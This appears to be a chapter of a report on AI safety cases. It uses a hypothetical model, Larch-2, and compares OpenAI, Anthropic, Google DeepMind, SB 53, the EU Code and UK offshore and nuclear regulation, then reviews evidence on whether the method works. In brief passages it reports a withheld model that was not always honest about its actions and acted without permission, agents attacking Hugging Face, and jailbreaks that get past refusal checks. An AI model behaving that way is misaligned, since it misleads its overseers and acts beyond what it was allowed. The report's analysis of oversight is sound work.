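The second row follows advice from Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to compare the success rate they claimed for a safeguard with its actual rate after release. If Larch-2 refuses exactly 98% of requests and the failures are independent, staff will see an average of four failures a week. They will reach the limit of ten in about 0.7% of weeks, or roughly one false alarm every two and a half years. If the refusal rate drops to 94%, they have a 77% chance of noticing in the first week and nearly 95% within two. With a lower limit, staff would notice the drop sooner but get more false alarms,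 which they might start to ignore.

The weekly test also covers only requests that the staff already know. If someone invents a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions), the measured rate can stay at 98% while real attackers succeed every time. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest updating the case when a new jailbreak appears. They also mention updating it at regular intervals, which may catch changes that nobody thought to monitor.

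Few companies could repeat a full review after every small change. Buhl and colleagues recommend that the scope list which changes the existing case covers and which require updating it, such as further training or wider access. It is best to write this list before anyone proposes a particular change, because a team that wants to release a change soon is likely to see it as minor.

Tracing the affected claims by hand is tedious, but a program can do it if the team has recorded the links between assumptions, evidence and claims. Bishop and Bloomfield were already planning software to record such links in 1998. A program can't detect links that the team failed to record.

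### An update that breaks an assumption

Suppose that Larch-2, version 2.0, has been on sale for four months, and its safety case rests on two claims.

- Claim 1: Larch-2 cannot write working attack code. It failed in all of 200 attempts, and its training data went through the filter.
- Claim 2: Staff will suspend anyone who uses Larch-2 to find flaws for an attack before the attack succeeds. In drills, they needed two days. An attacker needs at least five, mostly to write the attack code.

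Another team produces version 2.1 by training the model on 50,000 bug reports to make it better at repairing software. Nobody puts the reports through the filter. The extra training uses 1% of the computation that went into the original model. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows further training of up to 10% of the original computation, so a rule based on computation alone would not have required a new case.

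The data team should have checked the reports before training, but checks them afterwards. In a sample of 500, it finds 15 that include working attack code to demonstrate a flaw. That is 3%, far above the limit of one in 1,000, and equivalent to about 1,500 of the 50,000 reports. The assumption about the filter is therefore false for version 2.1, and claim 1 loses part of its support. The 200 failed attempts don't support the claim either, because they were made on version 2.0. When the testers repeat the attempts, version 2.1 writes working attack code in nine of them, so claim 1 is false.

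The figure of five days behind Claim 2 assumed that attackers had to write the code themselves. If version 2.1 writes it for them, they may need only one day, and staff who need two will be too late. The team could easily miss this connection, because Claim 2 appears to be about the staff and not the model, the table doesn't connect it with the filter, and the assumption is implicit in the figure.

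The company keeps selling version 2.0, whose case is unaffected. It runs the reports through the filter, which should remove about 97% of the 1,500 and leave around 45, or fewer than one report in 1,000. It then repeats the extra training, starting from version 2.0, and calls the result version 2.2. This model fails in all 200 attempts. The team restores both claims, adds the link between the filter and the five days to its records, and sends the case to the reviewers with a new version number and date.

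If version 2.1 had already been on sale, the company would have had to withdraw it and move its customers back to version 2.0, which it could do because the model runs on its own servers. Clymer and colleagues point out that developers can rely on monitoring for later dangers only if the weights are secure, since otherwise they can't take the model out of use. If the company had published the weights of version 2.1, it could not have withdrawn the model.

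## What AI developers and laws require

Larch-2's company chose to start its safety case early and keep it current. A real developer's obligations depend on its own policies and on the law where it sells its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made safety cases part of their procedures, and Anthropic publishes a similar document under another name. The EU's code of practice requires developers who follow it to justify the risks they accept, while California mostly requires developers to disclose what they did. Neither makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept its safety case, as the operator of a British oil platform must.

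### OpenAI

In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that has a model attempt tasks and reinforces whatever earns a high score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run on a frontier model. This documentation would come earlier than the release-time safety cases that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises, but it need not yet be a safety case itself. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines.

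A team that writes a safety case before a training run has to make claims about a model that doesn't exist yet. Larch-2's team could not know how good the model would become at finding flaws. The team could more easily support a claim about the training environment, such as that the model would have no route to the internet. Even then, a capable enough model might find a route that the team had overlooked.

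The documentation should cover three kinds of safeguard: training that discourages bad behaviour, containment that keeps the model away from outside systems, and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or release. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the proposed review.

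1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Somebody else writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
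5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might undermine the case, staff activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

The vetoes could make an approval much more informative. Suppose that each of three leaders wrongly rejects 10% of good runs and fails to reject half of the bad ones, and that they judge independently. If one veto stops a run, a good run passes with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a bad one with probability 0.5³, or about 0.13. An approval then multiplies the odds that the run is good by nearly six. If the majority decided instead, the probabilities would be 0.97 and 0.5, and an approval would only about double the odds. However, the vetoes would also stop more than a quarter of OpenAI's good runs. The real gain is probably smaller, because the three leaders work for the same company and read the same document, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

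The leaders in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. The guidelines call for the company to publish its findings after a serious incident, but they name only internal bodies and auditors as readers of the safety case.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advanced to its next stage. The three stages are research, use by OpenAI's employees and release to others. During research, the company relies heavily on containment and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model to behave as intended. As more people gain access, it relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the product.

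The argument therefore has to change from stage to stage. Suppose Larch-2's company argued that the model couldn't attack a hospital during training because it had no internet connection. That argument would no longer hold once customers connected Larch-2 to their networks, even if the model hadn't changed.

OpenAI's conclusions at each stage "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety framework, gives these bodies more definite roles. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees the decisions.

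AI developers do sometimes decide against a release. OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an interview with the company's head of safety systems, who said the model wasn't always honest about its actions and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision shows that OpenAI's process can reject a model, but it doesn't show how many bad models the process would accept. Outsiders may learn more from four organisations that agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them.

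### Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required an "affirmative case" once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels, according to the requirement quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, an overview from that year.

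Version 3.0 of the policy took effect in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic is to publish every three to six months, with some redactions. A Risk Report describes what the company's models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe, and which safeguards are in place, and then assesses the overall risk. Anthropic therefore has to argue for a conclusion as well as report test results.

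A Risk Report differs from a safety case mainly in scope. It covers all the models Anthropic has on the market, and when the company releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to explain how the new model changes the analysis. Because the report covers the models together, it can address risks that involve several of them, for example when an older model monitors a newer one and both might miss the same problems. But a hospital that wants to know about one model has to work out which parts of the argument apply to that model.

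Anthropic itself decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made that decision. High-risk cases also went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Version 3.0 provides for outside review in some circumstances, but it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic could therefore publish a Risk Report with an unfavourable conclusion and continue development. In most safety case methods, that conclusion would mean the company had no case for going ahead.

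### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the term "safety case." The September 2025 version requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. The safety case must show how the company has reduced the severe risks associated with that capability to an acceptable level. For capabilities that could speed up AI research, the requirement also applies to large-scale internal use, which could cause harm even if the model is never released.

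A model that stays below every level doesn't need a safety case. Google DeepMind uses tests to establish that a model is below them, so the developer's claim of inability comes before the safety case, not inside it. Suppose Larch-1's company had the same rule. After 200 failed attempts, it could record that the model was below the level and release it without explaining why 200 attempts were enough. To avoid this, the company could write an inability case for every model, like the one Google DeepMind published about scheming.

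Several committees may take part in the decision. When a model reaches an alert threshold, which the company sets as an early warning, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the framework's examples, which are two Google DeepMind councils (one for advanced AI and one for responsibility and safety) and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The framework lists them using "such as" and "and/or", so it doesn't specify which of them must approve the plan. The company publishes the framework and model cards, and it published a separate report on the framework's tests for Gemini 3 Pro, but it doesn't commit to publishing its safety cases.

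### California and the European Union

California's law SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards and uses outside assessors. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses, a summary of the risk assessments and the extent to which outside assessors took part.

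SB 53 requires developers to disclose information, but not to argue that their models are safe. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, but the developer decides what to promise in that framework. If Larch-1's company were large enough for these rules to apply, it could meet its duty to report by stating that the model had failed 200 attempts, that no outsiders had taken part and that the company considered the risk low. It would not have to give any reason to believe that conclusion.

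The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. A developer that follows the Code writes a framework and, for each model, a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed.

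This requires an argument, and the second item resembles the record of assumptions that Larch-2's team kept. But the Code doesn't specify the argument's form. A company can write a few paragraphs of prose without separating the claims or listing the defeaters it considered. The AI Office can demand information and take action against a developer, but the developer doesn't need the Office to accept the report before selling the model. The public may see only a summary, so outsiders often can't judge the argument.

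OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released on 28 May, to meet both sets of rules. In nearly the same words as the Code, the company commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and when this justification may lapse. The framework sorts models into three tiers of capability. For cyberattacks, a second-tier model can give small organisations substantial help, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches the third tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

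The document defines severe harm partly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But its passage on accepting risk doesn't say how probable such harm must be to become unacceptable, and the tiers mostly describe abilities. Two readers could therefore agree on every fact in a justification and still disagree about its conclusion.

OpenAI has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation, such as secret campaigns to influence elections. It believes that monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than testing before release. A justification for accepting the risks would then depend on how quickly staff notice and stop a campaign. The claim about novel attacks in the cyber template similarly depends on a fast response.

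According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will reconsider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. This rule would have required a revision after Larch-2's training on bug reports, and probably after Larch-1 got its new browser.

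### British offshore installations

British law requires more of companies that operate oil and gas platforms. Under the current regulations, from 2015, a company may not operate a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The case must show that the company has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident, has evaluated the risks, and has taken or will take measures to control them. The company must then follow the procedures in the case, review the whole case at least every five years, and get the regulator to accept any material changes before making them.

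The regulator can therefore stop a company because its argument is poor, without proving that the platform is dangerous. Under SB 53, a Californian official who realised that attackers could buy code would have no power to delay Larch-1 for that reason. An offshore-style regulator could reject the safety case, and the company would have to answer the objection before it sold anything.

Operators don't have to publish their safety cases, but the workforce's elected safety representatives can read them. OpenAI's guidelines include a similar provision for incidents. According to 卜, employees could apply to see the original records of a misaligned model's behaviour during an investigation.

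### Whether a developer could meet such a rule

A similar rule for AI would work only if developers could write adequate cases. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute wrote in early 2025 that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct one, and the institute does not appear to have withdrawn this. OpenAI made a similar admission in September 2026 when it called safety cases an aspiration.

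No developer appears to have published a complete safety case, meaning one that covers all the severe risks of a frontier model in a stated setting and includes the evidence. Google DeepMind's published case covers only scheming, and Anthropic's sabotage reports cover only harm from the models' own misaligned actions. OpenAI's two posts describe what its safety cases are for and what they should contain. The companies may have fuller cases that they keep confidential.

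If a law demanded complete cases now, the regulator would have to refuse every frontier model or accept arguments with known gaps. Accepting them could still be useful if the regulator listed the gaps and attached conditions, as in the conditional approvals that Bishop and Bloomfield describe. For example, the regulator might allow Larch-1's company to sell only to 50 firms until it had tested people who buy attack code. But companies and officials might get used to the gaps and treat the case as paperwork, as happened with the Nimrod.

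### Proposals for common standards

In late 2026, several companies proposed shared rules. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026) quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could change as safety techniques improve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a second principle, that a company should demonstrate that it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set level of capability.

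That demonstration would amount to a safety case if it had to explain why the safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. They argue that common standards would let companies keep developing more capable models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI says its own pause in training hurt its competitive position, and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards.

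To set the levels, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. If a model assigns probability P to a text of N tokens (the words or parts of words that the model processes), then

perplexity = P^(−1/N).

A lower perplexity means better prediction. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a text, but the first divides it into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,300. If the first model's perplexity is 10, the second's is 10^(1000/1300), or about 5.9, although both predict the text equally well.

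Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, but Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. New tools such as Larch-1's browser would not change a model's perplexity either, so a rule based on perplexity alone would not have required a new demonstration for the browser. The other evaluations would have to detect such changes. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

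On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws on the pace of AI development. He also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Reece thinks this would limit runaway self-improvement. The delay would also give people some time to examine the new model, though less than a full-time team would have needed to review Google DeepMind's scheming case.

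An earlier OpenAI post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, calls for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such definitions would make safety cases easier to compare, though they would not settle how much risk is acceptable. For example, a standard might specify how long testers must try to bring out a dangerous ability before a company may claim that its model lacks it.

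thezvi also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If the companies control it, they will have an interest in standards that their own models can meet. But they also know which tests are practical, and each has a reason to stop its competitors from doing less.

The table compares the existing requirements. The entries for deciding bodies at the three companies rest partly on policies from 2025.

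| Actor | Method | Needed for each model | Who decides | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety review at each stage; guidelines for training runs, with a dissenting report and vetoes | Safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning, ideally a safety case | Company leaders, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them | Frameworks, guidelines and, under the guidelines, findings after serious incidents |
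| Anthropic | Regular assessment of risks across its models | An explanation of how a much more capable model changes the last Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust in high-risk cases | Policy and redacted Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | Tests against capability levels, then review of a safety case | A safety case, if the model reaches a critical level | Company councils | Framework, model cards and some test reports |
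| California, SB 53 | The developer's own framework | Transparency report | The developer | Framework and transparency report |
| EU Code of Practice | Framework with rules for assessing and accepting risk | Model Report with a justification | The developer; the AI Office can act against it | Summaries, where necessary |
| UK offshore regulations | Identify major hazards, evaluate and control the risks, review at least every five years | A safety case for each installation | The regulator, before operation | No general duty to publish the case |

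## Evidence on whether safety case methods work

British law requires oil platform operators to write safety cases, and several AI developers have chosen to write similar documents. Both policies rest on the assumptions that a good method leads to better cases and that better cases lead to safer systems. Researchers have rarely tested these assumptions, though engineers can give many arguments for them, some based on accidents such as the Nimrod crash.

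### Why a method is hard to test

The obvious test is to count accidents. Suppose 100 companies use a safety case method, 100 similar companies follow a detailed rulebook instead, and each runs one system. Under the rulebook, a system has a serious accident about once in 1,000 years, and the safety case method halves that rate. If researchers watch both groups for five years, the chance that they see no accident at all is

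0.999⁵⁰⁰ × 0.9995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47.

If they see one accident, they still learn little, since it could easily have happened in either group. They would need roughly 50,000 years of operation in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a hundred systems in each group, that would take 500 years.

The groups being compared are also seldom similar. Governments tend to demand safety cases for the most dangerous installations, so plants with safety cases might have worse accidents than plants without them even if the method works. Comparing one industry before and after it adopts safety cases is difficult because other things can change at the same time. The UK adopted offshore safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion, and a disaster like that is likely to make companies improve their equipment and training too. If accidents then became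 rarer, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from safety cases.

Researchers could instead judge the safety cases themselves, but they would need a measure of quality that doesn't favour one method. Reviewers who trained in Goal Structuring Notation may prefer any case that uses it. For a fairer test, researchers could give several teams the same system, with dangers that only the researchers know about, and assign each team a method at random. They could then count how many of the dangers each case covers. To test whether diagrams help readers, they could plant ten flaws in Larch-1's case, give half of 60 engineers the case as a diagram and the other half the same case in plain prose, and count the flaws each person finds. Neither experiment would show whether a real company would fix the problems its engineers found.

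### The York warning

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They write that accounts of safety cases in large projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. The main evaluation they cite, a 2017 NASA report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, relied on published literature and interviews about people's own experience. Sujan and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that safety cases in healthcare lacked empirical evaluation. The York researchers list obstacles to better evidence, including a shortage of control studies, confidential data, few public examples and little funding.

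One question is whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and under what conditions. Money a company spends on a safety case can't also go toward more testing or meeting a strict technical standard, so a safety case could do some good and still be a poor use of the money.

They warn that without better evidence, the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy". They are particularly concerned about the gap between the methods and tools that researchers propose and the work that engineers do. Research papers tend to simplify the problems that companies face. Researchers have also published many templates, but there are very few reports of anyone reusing them, especially in another organisation. Such reports are rare partly because so few engineers publish their experiences. The York researchers add that companies that adopt untested ideas may make their practice worse.

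Most claims about safety cases connect two things, such as a team having a safety case and understanding its risks better. The York researchers call this a variance theory. They also ask for process theories, which explain how one leads to the other. For Larch-1, a process theory might be that writing down step 1 makes the team ask how attackers get their code, a specialist mentions that criminals sell it, and managers then restrict the release. Researchers could check each link without waiting for an attack. They might find, for example, that specialists raise the problem but managers ignore them, in which case a clearer diagram wouldn't help.

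A study might also show when a theory holds. For example, the York researchers suggest that safety cases may help only if their authors expect a regulator to review them rigorously, or that designers may take a contradiction in the case seriously only if they respect the person who found it. Another possibility is that safety cases work mainly by making engineers understand their own system. If so, a company that let a language model draft the case might lose that benefit even if the draft was good.

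A proposed study of aircraft software would compare three kinds of assurance: a structured safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log in a table, and the documents required by the DO-178C standard. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well engineers understood and controlled how software failures contribute to hazards. They would also count the safety events caused by the software over five years of operation. One hypothesis is that a clearer and more rigorous argument makes little difference for wheel-brake software on a piloted airliner, but reduces safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground, which is a less familiar problem.

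This would be expensive, and the York researchers doubt that managers would pay to assure the same system more than once. But if each method is used on a different system, any difference in the results may come from the systems or the teams. They therefore expect case studies of real projects to be more practical than experiments. They distinguish case studies from worked examples, which can explain a method but can't show that it works elsewhere. Much of the support for the methods proposed for AI comes from worked examples. RobotCorp was a role-play, Mylius analysed a published sketch, and Hawkins's insulin pump was a simplified illustration.

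### Interviews with nine practitioners

Some evidence comes from people who use safety cases at work. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from a US federal certifying agency and two university researchers. The interviewees had between six and 25 years of experience, in fields including cars, railways, aviation and medical devices. After interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the team asked them to rate the importance of each benefit and obstacle from 1 to 5.

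| Benefit | Interviewees who mentioned it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer communication of the safety argument | 7 | 3.86 |
| More rigorous thinking about safety | 3 | 3.86 |
| A way to argue for new systems that no rules cover yet | 2 | 3.71 |
| Diagrams that are easy to understand | 4 | 3.14 |

One assessor said that a safety case helps the agency say exactly what is wrong, so manufacturers understand what the agency wants. A safety analyst said that writing down the argument made people notice assumptions and ask whether they had evidence for them.

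The highest-rated obstacle was navigating a large safety case, especially as a diagram. This is consistent with the last row of the table, since a diagram can use simple symbols and still be too big to follow. The second was keeping the case up to date when the software changes. Interviewees blamed weak tools for both problems, and also blamed the second on the separation of safety case work from ordinary software development. The third was the skill needed to write a convincing argument, which is hard to acquire because companies rarely share real examples. Seven of the nine advised starting early and updating often. Cheng and colleagues remark that the safety literature often repeats this advice but engineers rarely follow it.

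To check their analysis, the researchers had a colleague sort the interview statements independently and dropped any theme on which the two sortings agreed too little. This makes it more likely that the themes reflect what the nine interviewees said. It doesn't show that the interviewees were right about the effects of safety cases, because nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no safety case.

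The sample is also small and probably biased in favour of safety cases. The researchers invited 45 people they knew personally or had found through software safety conferences and workshops, and nine took part. Engineers who had given up on safety cases were less likely to be on such a list. Even if the nine had been a random sample, seven mentions out of nine would be consistent with a rate of about 40% to 97% among all practitioners (a 95% confidence interval). The ratings seem to come from fewer than nine people, since an average of 3.86 is possible with seven whole-number ratings but not with nine.

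The interviews are more useful as a source of theories to test. It is interesting that people on both sides of an approval, developers and assessors, value the structure. Researchers can also look for the specific mechanism in Cheng and colleagues' study, that writing an argument exposes assumptions without evidence.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that researchers at an AI company who have to explain why a model is safe will reason worse about whether it is. He thinks the effect is stronger because the company probably wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case, and would pressure the authors to make it look good.

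He would rather have companies publish a risk report, a collection of the important evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risks. It would cover security incidents, misbehaviour by models, broken commitments, employees' views and any risk that the evidence can't rule out. It would present the strongest arguments on both sides but need not estimate the level of risk. Experts with no financial ties to the company would review the report and say whether the redactions hide anything important. Ideally, such experts would also write it, with the same access as employees.

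Greenblatt considers the important counterargument that a lack of evidence counts against going ahead if a company must make a safety case, but may look like permission if the company only has to report evidence of risk. In the second case, the company also controls which evidence anyone looks for. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that a badly argued case would alarm people enough to make them act. He would still let a company include a safety case in the risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

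Greenblatt's pessimism is partly about what companies will do under competition. His *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) discusses a much stricter kind of safety case, which might have to show that a company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its whole lifetime is below 0.25%. A company that can't meet such a standard may write a weaker case and carry on.

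*Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that Greenblatt's criticism applies to "paper safety", in which people write a safety case merely to confirm a decision. It says a proper safety case brings together evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the suggestion that one must choose between a safety case and gathering evidence, but not the point about incentives, because a company that intends to release its model anyway has little reason to produce a proper safety case.

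Some anecdotal evidence also counts against Greenblatt's view. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, a collection of expert opinions, quotes a researcher who says that thinking about a comprehensive safety case led him to a neglected safeguard. He concluded that developers may need a varied group of AI models whose faults are unlikely to coincide. One researcher's experience can't show what usually happens, and he may not have been under pressure to defend a product. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research post separately objects that calling the document a risk report would hardly encourage its authors to discuss extreme dangers. This objection applies more to the change of name than to Greenblatt's proposal that outsiders write the report.

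Greenblatt and Cheng's safety analyst in effect have rival theories about how the process of writing a safety case affects the result, and an experiment could compare them. Researchers could give 40 safety engineers the same test results and incident logs for a model, including five signs of danger that are easy to overlook. Half would write a safety case and half a risk report. The researchers would tell some engineers in each group that the company plans to release the model whatever they write. If Greenblatt is right, the engineers writing safety cases should leave out more of the danger signs, especially if they were told about the planned release. If both groups leave out about as many, the format matters less than he thinks.

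His objection is therefore partly to the idea of a safety case, since any safety case argues for a conclusion that its writers may want to believe. The rest is about who writes it and what happens if it fails. A reader's comment on the copy of the post titled *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* says things would be quite different if somebody evaluated safety cases and could stop research when the safety was questionable. The arrangement for British oil platforms is closer to that.

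### The Fingleton review

British nuclear safety cases do face an evaluator with that power, and critics complain that this has made them too long. In 2025, the government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on making nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) reports that safety cases have become so long, complex and technical that people may miss what matters. Some companies and regulators pay consultants to do much of the assessment, and the consultants have little incentive to keep it simple.

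According to Fingleton, companies often add detail and safeguards because they expect the regulator to want them. One company told the taskforce that it had rejected modular construction, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would disapprove, but the regulator said nobody had asked. The designers of one reactor added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility, and the regulator accepted the argument.

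These examples are about excessive caution in general, and only some of the excess is in the safety cases. They also don't show how common the problem is. Fingleton's main text doesn't reference the consultation responses or the evidence behind the case studies, partly to let people speak openly, so readers can't easily check them. The taskforce's job was to find ways to speed up projects, which probably attracted complaints about delay.

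Still, Haddon-Cave, who was investigating a fatal crash, also criticised military safety cases for being too long. Fingleton was studying an industry that he says has an excellent safety record. Their shared criticism is more convincing than it would be if both inquiries had followed accidents. The industry's good record doesn't show whether long safety cases are worth their cost. They may have helped to prevent accidents, or the industry might have been just as safe with shorter ones.

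The review criticises how companies produce safety cases, not the idea of them. It recommends a "reset" that would remove duplication, shorten the documents and return them to their original purpose of helping operators run a plant safely. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), UK ministers agree that safety cases are too detailed and want concise ones that the operators own and understand. The chief nuclear inspector, Finnerty, was more cautious about how easy this would be. S&P Global quotes him as saying that the recommendation is less definitive than some others and needs a "mindset shift" by regulators and industry.

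The nuclear regulator, ONR, has begun to address the complexity of safety cases. Its *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) reports that senior executives from the sites have committed to simpler safety cases, with new methods fully in place by mid-2027. Its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced new guidance in June. A shorter case is easier to use, but a team that cuts 400 pages to 100 may also cut an assumption that a later engineer needs to know about.

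The reset could provide some of the evidence that the York researchers found missing. Before a site changes its safety case, researchers could ask its operators to find, for example, a tank's highest safe temperature and the reason for that limit, and record how long the answers take and how often they are wrong. The researchers could repeat the exercise with the shorter case, using different questions of similar difficulty. If some sites changed a year before others, comparing the two groups over that year would help separate the effect of shorter cases from that of the government's other nuclear reforms, provided those reforms reached all the sites at about the same time.
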